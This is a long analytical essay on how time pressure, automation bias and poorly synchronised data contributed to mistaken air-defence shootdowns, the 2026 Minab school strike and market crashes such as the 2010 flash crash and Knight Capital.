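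The cadets in the aircraft experiment had military training but not this kind of experience. Kahn and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with mid-career and senior officers, who might be more or less prone to automation bias. To test Klein's argument, such a study would also need to vary the time limit and include both cases the officers know from their own work and cases that only look familiar.

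## Mistaken shootdowns in air defence

Air defence crews have supervised fast machines for decades. When a crew shoots down the wrong aircraft, investigators can sometimes reconstruct the event to the second. Their reports help show whether the crew had too little time to find the information that would have stopped them from firing, or had enough time but failed to find it for another reason.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

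On July 3, 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a radar and missile system that tracks many aircraft at once and records what it detects. The timeline of the shootdown comes from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's report and his superiors' comments.

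| Ship's time | Distance (nautical miles) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 9:47 | 47 | Radar detects the airliner at 900 feet |
| 9:50 | 40 | The crew hears a report of an Iranian F-14 fighter |
| 9:51 | 28 | Vincennes tells its headquarters it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 9:52 | 20 | The captain holds fire as the aircraft climbs through 10,000 feet |
| 9:53 | 15 to 16 | The aircraft does not answer a last warning, and a sailor soon reports that it is descending |
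| 9:54:05 | About 10 | The captain turns the firing key |
| 9:54:43 | 8 | Two missiles hit the airliner at 13,500 feet |

The radar data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and sending a civilian code. The crew of the Vincennes, who were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, believed it was an F-14 diving at them to support the gunboats.

The error began with the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the coded reply. An operator pointed it at Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both airliners and fighters, and once received a military code that US intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. The reply may have come from a fighter on the ground, because the operator had to move the query area by hand to follow the airliner. The code never appeared again, but the airliner remained labelled as an F-14. A sailor also looked for the flight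 in the airline timetable and missed it. Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, attributes this partly to the dark room, the time zone difference and the flight's 27-minute delay.

The misreading of the climb is harder to explain. A sailor who relayed information about air contacts reported repeatedly that the aircraft was descending, although the sailor's own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's chief adviser on air threats did not check the console directly in front of him before repeating this to the captain. The large screens the captain watched could not show altitude.

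Cox attributes the confusion to a reused track number. The airliner had been track 4474, but the computer changed its number to 4131, which the frigate USS Sides was using for the same aircraft. The computer then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet over the Gulf of Oman that was descending toward a carrier. When Captain William Rogers asked about 4474, the crew answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

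*The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School paper, treats the mix-up as only one possible explanation. General George Crist, who headed Central Command, favoured "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure what is happening reject information that doesn't fit. The reused number could explain one wrong answer, but it doesn't easily explain why the sailor kept reporting a descent as the aircraft came closer. Both explanations could be true, since a wrong answer about 4474 would have confirmed what the crew already expected.

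Seven minutes and five seconds passed between detection and the decision to fire, and Rogers knew of the possible threat for about four of those minutes. Crist put the time the captain had to decide at less than a minute. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that the first report of a descent came 20 to 30 seconds before the decision. That was long enough to check the altitude readout, which takes only a few seconds, but perhaps not long enough to work out why colleagues disagreed with the console.

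Rogers also gained a minute or two by not firing at 20 miles. During that time he received a false report that the aircraft was descending, so waiting strengthened his mistaken belief.

The two reviewing officers disagreed about whether reporting the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. Crist thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it unlikely to have decided the outcome, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. He added that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have treated the aircraft as "unidentified assumed hostile". If Crowe was right, the rules mattered more than the misreading. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the US had made clear that captains did not have to wait for an attacker to shoot first. This reduced the risk of another attack like the one on the Stark, but it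 made a mistaken shootdown more likely.

Rogers's own choices had also shortened the time available. He had left his assigned station to pursue the gunboats and, according to Cox, entered Iranian waters against standing orders. Crowe acknowledged that Aegis loses much of its advantage in warning time when it operates close to an airfield.

Commander David Carlson, the captain of Sides, reached the right conclusion about the aircraft from about 18 miles away. His radar showed it climbing gradually, he detected no signals typical of an F-14, and it did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. He assumed that Vincennes had better information and did not pass on his assessment. This was a failure of synchronisation, because the officer who understood the situation and the officer about to fire did not share what they knew in time.

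### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air defences shot down a British military aircraft and a US Navy fighter (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*). The Patriot system, which had failed to fire at Dhahran in 1991, shot down both aircraft.

On March 23, a British Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission. Patriot's software compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The display showed the supposed missile coming straight at the battery. The crew had about one minute to decide. They sent an IFF query, got no reply and fired, killing both men in the aircraft.

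A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, published in 2004, found the criteria too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the kinds Iraq might use. The Tornado's IFF had probably failed. The battery could query aircraft in the encrypted military mode but had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, which is unencrypted. Some of its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, which limited contact with headquarters. The crew had trained to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in recognising false alarms.

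The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. By contrast, waiting on Vincennes brought another false report. But if the Tornado had been a real anti-radiation missile, the crew tracking it might have died waiting. They couldn't safely have waited longer, but planners could have tightened the criteria before the war.

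On April 2, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks. Since Iraq fired few missiles, the board thought crews could have exercised more control.

Automation bias fits the Tornado case much better than the Vincennes case. In Kuwait, the Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification from the machine, so training them to distrust their equipment might have helped. Such training would not have corrected the error on Vincennes, where the crew held to a wrong belief that the machine's data contradicted.

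### USS Gettysburg, 2024

On the night of December 21 to 22, 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. One missile destroyed the first jet after both crew members had ejected. Another missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the second jet, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy published a redacted investigation in December 2025.

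The strike group had attacked Houthi forces in Yemen that evening, and the Houthis answered with drones and cruise missiles earlier than the crew expected. Air Force Times reports that commanders then reassigned some of the strike jets to air defence, which surprised the captain of Gettysburg. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had failed for about three hours. The crew came to believe that all friendly aircraft had landed. When two jets appeared on the ship's screens as "unknown", the crew took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

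Several things had left the crew with less information just before this. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) describes a change of shift, a faulty radar on the surveillance aircraft overhead, and a helicopter landing that reduced the coverage of the ship's own radar. The IFF equipment was also failing intermittently and sometimes displayed out-of-date replies. The sailors on duty did not know this, so they could take the lack of a friendly reply as evidence of an enemy. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators criticised the crew for relying too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

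The passages that TWZ quotes from the investigation list the defective IFF and Link 16 among the circumstances that made firing the wrong decision. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed, which is hard to reconcile with its own account of the faults. A senior Navy officer said the service had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis.

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described a more specific software problem months before the Navy released its findings. By his account, one operator on Gettysburg received a friendly IFF reply from the jet before the helicopter landing interrupted the radar. Another, he wrote, recognised the jet from its radar signals and reported this by pressing a button, but the message got stuck in the computer. Eyer relied on unnamed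 people who knew parts of the story, but if he is right, two operators correctly identified the jet and both identifications were lost.

Investigators concluded that sailors and officers across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The sailors and officers had failed to give "forceful backup", which means speaking up about a mistake and insisting. Eyer writes that a woman on the carrier did say over the air defence radio that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for the crew to take notice.

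This conclusion fits the first jet better than the second. At 11:25 p.m. universal time, a lawyer on the strike group's staff noticed that a supposed missile had a friendly track, and a voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Gettysburg fired both missiles between 11:25 and 11:26. The officer overseeing the battle for the strike group did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. That officer was on the loop and had authority to stop the cruiser, but the delay was several times as long as the interval between the shots. Investigators still thought the admiral in charge should have prevented the second shot.

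Poor preparation made it harder for the crew to use the time available. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only 7 of the previous 45 days, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The cruiser had not helped plan that night's strikes, and many of its crew did not know when the jets would return. The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of joint training, backup and cohesion, and doesn't mention the defective equipment. A Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem was not limited to cruisers, which suggests that human failings were not the only cause. But more than 30 Navy warships fought in the region, so the fault alone cannot explain why Gettysburg shot down a friendly jet.

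### Aircraft lost in the Iran war, 2026

Four US fighters have gone down in apparent friendly fire during the war with Iran, but very little is publicly established about why.

Three F-15Es went down over Kuwait on March 2, 2026, during Iranian attacks with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Central Command attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. In *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo*, Valduga (2026) reports that experts who later studied images concluded that a missile from an F/A-18 had hit at least one of the jets. If so, a pilot rather than a ground crew may have made at least one of the mistakes. Valduga adds that the public information still doesn't fully explain how the aircraft were misidentified.

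On December 4, an F-16 went down near the Strait of Hormuz, and its pilot ejected safely. Two days later, Central Command gave its first public explanation, a preliminary finding of "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). Its statement mentioned earlier Iranian drone and missile threats and a "highly dynamic operating environment". Slayton (2026, *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’*) writes that it is unclear whether anything directly hit the jet. According to Abraham, an unnamed official told the Associated Press that US forces had fired on the jet.

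The statements about the two incidents do not explain what the sensors showed, how long anyone had to decide or whether software misclassified the aircraft, so it is too early to attribute any of the losses to speed or AI. First official accounts can also be wrong, as happened after the Vincennes shootdown. Crowe initially said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its air corridor. The investigation found that it was slower, climbing and inside the corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported.

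### How much speed explains

The better-documented cases differ in whether anyone had the right answer before the shot.

| Shot | Time to decide | Who or what had the right answer | Why it did not prevent the shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | About 4 minutes, with less than 1 at the end | The ship's own consoles and the captain of Sides | An adviser did not look, and Sides did not call |
| Tornado | About 1 minute | Probably nobody at the battery | IFF gave no reply, and the software's criteria were too broad |
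| Gettysburg, first jet | Enough, according to investigators | People elsewhere in the strike group | They did not insist |
| Gettysburg, second jet | About 1 minute after the first shot | Members of the strike group's staff | No order to stop came for almost 5 minutes |

Lack of time mattered most in the Tornado case and in the second shot from Gettysburg. On Vincennes, it made a simple check less likely but not impossible. It mattered least for the first jet that Gettysburg hit, if the investigators' judgment is sound. But the investigators knew the outcome, and the right message is easier to pick out afterwards than among dozens of others during an attack.

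None of these three crews is known to have relied on modern AI to identify aircraft. Crowe stressed that Aegis could not identify the type of aircraft it tracked and left that to people. Patriot did classify aircraft, but it used fixed criteria that people had written. The cases show that crews misused or misunderstood fast machines long before AI could recommend targets, and that human approval alone did not prevent these errors. They cannot show whether AI makes such errors more common. A program that weighed altitude, signals and timetables together might have recognised Flight 655 as an airliner, but one that had learned its own criteria might still have mistaken the Tornado for a missile, and an inquiry would have found its criteria harder to examine.

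### A fair comparison with successful engagements

Investigations of disasters can't show how often crews get fast decisions right. On the night of the Gettysburg shootdown, the strike group destroyed two cruise missiles and two drones, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. Air Force Times reports that the Houthis had tried to attack Navy forces more than 200 times since October 2023. Many of the crews facing those attacks may have worked under similar time pressure without hitting a friendly aircraft.

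The error rate also depends heavily on what is counted. In 2003, Patriot engaged nine Iraqi missiles and shot down two friendly aircraft, so 2 of 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were mistakes. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in that war, so Patriot shot down roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. The first figure indicates how far to trust a decision to fire, and the second how much danger pilots faced, although many flights never came near a Patriot battery.

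The large number of flights also makes false alarms hard to avoid. Suppose the software had recognised all nine missiles but mistaken one flight in 1,000 for a missile. Crews would have faced 41 false alarms and nine real ones, so about four out of five alarms would have been wrong even though the software classified 99.9 percent of flights correctly. If crews treat the software's overall accuracy as the chance that any given alarm is real, they will fire far too readily.

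A fair comparison would count the attacks that crews stopped, the attacks they missed, the friendly aircraft they shot down and the friendly aircraft they correctly left alone. It would also match cases by the time available, the state of the IFF equipment, the rules in force and the crew's training. A slow drone approaching alone is much easier to judge than a cruise missile arriving among returning jets. Reviewers should examine the recorded data without knowing what the contact turned out to be, because the same shot at an "unknown" looks prudent if it destroys a missile and reckless if it destroys a friendly jet.

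Navies could also use simulators to test whether more time prevents mistakes. They could replay the same contact to many crews, giving some an extra minute, others a clear display of altitude, and a third group both. If the extra minute made little difference but the display prevented most of the mistakes, slowing the engagement would be the wrong remedy.

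## The Minab school strike of February 2026

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, US missiles hit a school in Minab, a town in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. More than six years earlier, an analyst had noted that the target seemed to have become a school. The US military therefore had far longer to act on the warning than an air defence crew, which may have one minute to find out that it is about to hit the wrong aircraft. By late October the Pentagon had not published its investigation, so what the public knows about the decisions behind the strike comes mostly from unnamed officials who spoke to CNN, Bloomberg and other news organisations.

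### From naval base to school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school stood beside a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces separate from the regular army. Residents say the building was a military facility during the war with Iraq in the 1980s. Harici's *Senior US military officers ignored system alerts on obsolete targets* (2026), a summary of CNN's reporting, describes satellite pictures of the site from 2013 to 2025. In 2013 the school and the base shared one compound. By 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance. A football pitch was visible in 2017, and by 2018 the walls were painted pink and blue. A picture from December 2025 shows dozens of children in the yard.

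*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that the school also had a website and that Reuters found the school in Iranian business listings. But the US record for the base was more than 10 years old when the war began and still included the school building as part of the base.

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. Citing press reports, 25 members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote that the analyst recorded this in a digital tool that was not connected to the database staffs use to develop targets. Analysts reviewed the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. According to one of the senators, Kaine (2026), they kept revalidating the school as a legitimate military target.

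The database, called the Modernized Integrated Database, dates from the 1980s and depends on people typing in changes by hand. Its replacement, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), was years behind schedule. The analyst's note never reached the commanders who approved targets. A speed gap did not cause this synchronisation failure, since even a letter by post would have reached them in time.

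Old imagery alone does not explain the mistake. The Decoder reports that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the fence, the separate entrance and the pitch were visible from above. If that age is right, the imagery was several years newer than the written record and contradicted it. A reviewer who trusted the record could still have mistaken the school in the imagery for a base.

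### The rush to prepare targets

In the last days of February, President Trump asked for an overwhelming air assault, which left less time to compile targets, officials told Bloomberg. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (Yuan, 2026), a Chinese summary of CNN's report, says Pentagon leaders pressed junior officers to supply targets quickly. Analysts had thousands of records to update and could not finish. They started with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that most threatened US forces. Fixed sites such as the base in Minab came later, and many of their records had not been updated when the war began.

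Reviewing urgent cases first is safe only if no one acts on the other cases before they are reviewed. At Minab, the target moved to the strike list while its record was still in the review queue.

Both databases displayed warnings that information about Iranian targets needed updating before use. A senior officer had to approve each target before it was added to the strike list. CNN's sources said that senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency", and two of the sources said this contributed directly to the strike on the school.

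Public accounts do not establish how many records carried such a warning. If hundreds did, the warning would not have made the school stand out. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 2 percent of buildings change use each year. After ten years, about 18 percent of the records would be wrong, so more than four in five warnings would be for buildings whose use had not changed. An officer who had checked a dozen and found no problem might start to treat the warning as a formality. But a nearly one-in-five chance that a building's use has changed is still a very strong reason to check before bombing it.

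Checking the records would not have taken long by the standards of war planning. If 1,000 records needed half an hour each, 20 analysts working 12-hour days could have checked them all in just over two days. The senators note that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. Less of that time may have been useful if the request for a larger assault came only at the end. But the United States had chosen the date of its own attack, so the shortage of time was what Amoroso and colleagues call induced rather than inherent.

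The Pentagon had also cut the staff responsible for preventing such mistakes. Central Command's team of civilian-harm specialists had shrunk from ten people to one, according to Harici. A tenfold cut in reviewers reduces the time available for each case as much as a tenfold rise in targets would. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's civilian-protection centre from 2024, told TribLive that staff knew the lists of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, were out of date.

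### The strike and the number of dead

February 28 was a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Teachers heard that Tehran was under attack and began calling parents to collect their children. Just Security puts the strike between about 10:00 and 10:45 a.m., but Forensic Architecture, a London research group, puts the first impacts at about 11:22. The group reconstructed the attack from videos, satellite pictures and testimony. By its account, nine strikes landed in the area within a minute and a half, and the school was the fourth building hit. Witnesses described a second hit on a prayer room where the principal had gathered surviving pupils. Some local officials counted three hits on the school, but later investigations confirmed two missiles.

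More strikes on the area followed at about 2:30 p.m. Iranian news outlets had been reporting a strike on a girls' school since 1:47, and Forensic Architecture argues that US forces could have reassessed the site in the roughly 43 minutes between. To do so, a headquarters on the first day of a war would have had to notice the reports, match the school to an entry on its own target list and stop missiles that might already have been in the air. The supervisors' delay may have been too long in this case, but only for the later strikes.

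Counts of the dead differ. *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen) gives the Iranian state media figures. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports the counts from the Minab prosecutor and a United Nations fact-finding mission.

| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media | 182 | 168 |
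| US senators, from press reports | At least 175 | About 120 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156 | 120 |
| UN fact-finding mission | 157 | 123 |

The prosecutor's total of 156 consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and an unborn child. The UN mission's total differs by only one death, so about 156 is the most credible figure. The higher figures date from the first weeks, when workers were still identifying remains.

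### The Pentagon's unpublished investigation

Within a week, military analysts had completed the first two stages of a battle damage assessment, the standard review of what a strike hit, and these indicated that the US was responsible. The New York Times (2026) reported the same preliminary finding on March 11. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that Admiral Cooper had ordered a formal investigation that could lead to disciplinary action. The Pentagon assigned it to a general from outside Central Command.

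Lawmakers say the general submitted a report in April. Central Command held on to it, and a US official told CNN that the failures went back years and needed further examination. By early July nobody had ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency usually reviews all available intelligence. CNN's sources called this omission unprecedented for such a notable strike. The official responded that the investigation replaced the third stage and had to be independent of any agency with a role in the strike. This concern is reasonable, because the Defense Intelligence Agency reportedly supplied the outdated information.

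Central Command's handling of the interviews with people involved in the strike is harder to defend. CNN's sources said only a handful of officers could read them, even though commanders were still choosing targets in Iran. Those commanders therefore missed the feedback from the war's worst known mistake, and Klein and Kahneman would consider such feedback essential to sound quick judgment.

The administration's public position has been vague. Trump first blamed Iran. In July he said old intelligence or a mistake was possible, but doubted there could be "a conclusive report". A White House official told CNN that the US does not target civilians. Cooper said in May that the investigation was "coming to an end", according to Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026). Shalev reports that Cooper also conceded the investigation had "correlated"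 the strike with an American missile. As of September, the military had still not officially accepted responsibility.

### The UN mission's finding

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed a war crime by launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the missiles had hit the building they were aimed at and were not strays from the attack on the base. In its view, US forces knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian site and acted recklessly. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply.

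The finding is compatible with the Pentagon's statement that it does not target civilians, because recklessness does not require an intention to hit a school. Whether the strike was reckless depends largely on what the approving officers knew. An officer who is warned that a record is old knows that nobody has recently confirmed what the building is, even without knowing that it is a school. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply.

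### The dispute over AI

Some early coverage blamed Claude, the language model in Maven, for choosing the school. Defense One (2026) objected that Claude was only one part of a larger targeting system. In March, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that humans were to blame. They said the base was a "deliberate target", one that planners select long in advance, and probably came from a list that the US had compiled over decades. At the time, the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets. People would have reviewed the base again 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but they would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared old and new pictures.

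Albergotti goes further and argues that AI would probably not have made this error, since an internet search or a comparison of satellite pictures could have revealed the school. This is plausible as a claim about what AI can do, but it does not establish what the military's software did. His sources were also partly describing usual practice rather than what they knew had happened at Minab.

Bloomberg's September investigation, which drew on officials involved in the Pentagon's review, gave AI a larger role. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises the officials' account of a "cascade of preventable failures": flawed intelligence, outdated satellite pictures, staff cuts and overreliance on AI for work that used to take analysts hours. The newsletter's headline overstates these findings, which list AI as one cause among several. Bloomberg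 also reported that Maven had recommended the site, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). David Petraeus, a retired general who once headed Central Command, said he believed a person had made the final decision.

These accounts conflict less than the argument over blame suggests. People created the inaccurate record and failed to correct it. Maven could then have taken the site from that record, ranked it and presented it to an officer, who approved it. In that case, the software would have passed on the human error faster and made an unchecked record look like a finished recommendation.

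"Overreliance" could cover two mistakes, though. Staff may have accepted the site because Maven recommended it, which would be an error of commission. Or they may have taken the lack of an alert in Maven as a sign that the record was sound, assuming that software with so many sources would flag a stale one. That error of omission would be strange, because the databases did carry warnings. The full review could settle which mistake occurred by showing what was on the screen when the officer approved the target.

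### A slower pace or a better database

Another month of preparation would probably have helped, even with the same database, provided that someone spent it on this site and could change the official entry. Analysts might have reached the low-priority records, and the picture from December 2025 would have shown them children in the yard. But reviewers working at a peacetime pace had missed the change or failed to correct the record several times since 2019. The case therefore supports the argument about review capacity, though extra time does not correct for careless review.

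A slower rate of attack might have saved the children even if nobody had corrected the old error in the record. At about 100 targets a day, the pre-Maven pace that CSIS's figures imply, the US would probably not have reached a low-priority fixed site on the first day. Iran closed its schools nationwide that morning, so a strike the next day would probably have destroyed an empty building.

If the database had been correct, planners would almost certainly not have aimed the missiles at the school, even at the same hurried pace. Military experts told Albergotti that planners would have removed the target had anyone identified it as a school. The base next door might still have been on the list, and an attack on it could have harmed people at the school. This answer, the more certain of the two, supports attributing the strike to old, poorly synchronised data. But a database with thousands of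 entries stays correct only if people keep checking it, so the shortage of reviewers would have had to be solved years earlier.

Commanders could also have prevented the strike with the same database and schedule, by treating the warning as a reason to hold off on attacking any site until someone had rechecked it. Waiting might mean losing a mobile launcher, but the base in Minab was not going to move, and taking a few days to look at it again would have done the campaign very little harm.

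## Fast systems acting on one another in markets and cyber defence

Several people handled the outdated record before the strike in Minab, and any of them could have stopped it. When one machine's output goes straight into another, an error can spread before anyone sees it. Financial markets provide the best evidence of how this happens, because exchanges record the time of every trade. In cyber defence, machines already act on each other's output every day.

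### Complexity and tight coupling

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his theory of "normal accidents" after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. His *Accidents, Normal* attributes such accidents to the combination of complexity and tight coupling. A system is complex in his sense if its parts affect one another in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot easily follow. It is tightly coupled if its steps cannot wait and must happen in a fixed order, with little spare time, equipment or staff.

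A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a dean can delay or reverse a mistaken decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, so people can understand a failure even when they can't stop it. In a system that is both complex and tightly coupled, small failures combine unexpectedly, and the effects spread before operators work out what is happening.

Operators at Three Mile Island could easily have handled any one of the four failures that occurred, but together the failures produced readings that were correct but misleading. The operators did what they had been trained to do and made things worse. About two hours into the accident, someone who had just arrived saw what the others had missed, which may have saved the rest of the core. A faster process would have left no time for that person to arrive. Any delay gives colleagues time to look and late reports time to come in, so an organisation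 that removes delays to gain speed also loses chances to catch errors.

Perrow also describes a dilemma about who should be in charge. Tight coupling favours central control, because only the top of the organisation sees the whole system and there is no time to consult. But complexity favours local control, because only the operators closest to a strange interaction can understand it. He sees no clear solution short of a massive redesign, and thinks society should abandon some of the most dangerous systems.

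Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue that Perrow is too pessimistic because he considers only one engineering remedy, adding backup parts, which does make a system more complex. Engineers can also loosen the coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far apart so that they have time to correct a mistake. Perrow himself accepts that system accidents are rare, and that Chernobyl and several other famous disasters resulted from more ordinary, avoidable mistakes. His theory is therefore more useful for identifying where a lack of slack is dangerous than for predicting how often accidents will happen.

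Dulac and colleagues add that accidents can happen without any part failing, as in the earlier example of the microphone and loudspeaker.

### Two safe programs in a loop

Two hypothetical countries, A and B, have network defences that respond automatically to suspicious probes. For each probe it receives, A's program sends back an average of 1.5 to trace the source, and B's sends back 0.8. Each program passes its tests because it stops when the incoming probes stop. But if the programs respond to each other, each full exchange multiplies the traffic by 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so it keeps growing. The table shows how much it grows in the 30 seconds an operator needs to disconnect one of them.

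| Time for one round | Rounds in 30 seconds | Growth in traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 3 | 1.7 times |
| 1 second | 30 | About 240 times |
| Half a second | 60 | About 56,000 times |

Neither country can find this fault by testing its own program, because the growth depends on the product of the two numbers. If B's program sent 0.6 probes, the product would be 0.9 and the exchange would die out. With slower rounds the exchange would still grow, but the operator would have time to end it while it was small.

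### The flash crash of 2010

Something similar happened in US markets on the afternoon of May 6, 2010. Share prices were already falling, partly because of worries about Greece's finances. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth more than $4 billion, to protect itself against further losses. Its program sold at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) explains that the selling raised the volume, which made the program sell faster.

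Much of that volume came from high-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second. According to the regulators' report, summarised in FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds after 2:45 p.m., about 49 percent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. The fund's program counted all of this as volume, although very little of it came from anyone who wanted to hold the contracts.

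A rough model shows when such a rule leads to runaway selling. Suppose each contract the program sells leads to *R* contracts of trading, and the program responds a minute later by selling another 0.09 × *R* contracts. If *R* is 5, the program's selling levels off at about 1.8 times the pace it would have without the feedback. If *R* is above about 11, the selling keeps accelerating. At 15, it eventually grows by 35 percent every minute. The ratio of 135 shows how far trading volume can exceed real demand, but it isn't a measure of *R* because it covers one group of traders for a few seconds.

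Futures prices fell about 3 percent between 2:41 and 2:44. Traders who profit from price differences between markets then bought the cheap futures and sold shares, which spread the fall to the stock market. Schapiro (2010), the market regulator's head, testified that the Dow Jones index of leading shares was down 3.9 percent for the day at 2:42 and lost another 573 points, or about 5.5 percent, in the next five minutes.

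An automatic rule then paused futures trading for five seconds. CME Group, which ran the futures exchange, reported that futures stopped falling at that point, while the share market, which had no such rule, kept falling. CME had an interest in crediting its own safeguard, but the contrast between the two markets supports its account. The pause seems to have helped by interrupting the loop, since five seconds was too short for anyone to understand the crash.

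The individual programs seem to have worked much as usual. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues examined records of every trade in these futures on May 6 and the three days before, and found that high-frequency traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell. This is the kind of accident Dulac and colleagues describe, in which parts that each work interact badly.

It is less clear how much blame the fund deserves. CME objected that the fund's sales were legitimate and made up less than 9 percent of trading during the period in which they took place. But the program's rule would produce roughly that share, so we can infer little from it about how much of the other trading the program set off. Chilton (2010), a member of the futures regulator, concluded in the statement *Crash Cart* that there was "no one culprit". After the program started, the fund's staff had about 13 minutes to switch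 it off before the pause, but they would first have had to realise that it was adding to the fall.

Other extreme price swings happen far too fast for people to correct them, though people can investigate them afterwards. Sandberg cites a 2013 study by Neil Johnson and colleagues, who linked these swings to a sudden change in the market's behaviour when there are more trading programs than strategies and too little time to process information. Many programs must then share a strategy, so they may all sell at once and find no buyers.

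### Knight Capital, 2012

A market loss can also continue for 45 minutes while people watch, as one did at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, a software fault cost the firm more than $460 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

In the days before, a technician had installed new code on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old trading function. Knight had stopped using that function in 2003 but never deleted it, and in 2005 programmers had moved the counter it used to detect when an order was complete. When customers' orders reached the eighth server, they turned on the old function, which kept trading without registering that the orders were filled. It made 4 million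 trades in 397 million shares from 212 customer orders, and the loss averaged about $10 million a minute.

Senior staff noticed the growing positions soon after the market opened, but their monitoring tool fell behind at high volumes, did not display the limits and sent no alarms. One account that held the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. At the fault's average pace, the account would have exceeded that limit in about a second, but nothing stopped trading when it did.

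Technicians then looked for the cause while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which turned on the old function there too. This was an example of the self-reinforcing error in Kott's list.

Knight also had a warning before trading began. From 8:01 a.m. until the market opened at 9:30, its system sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

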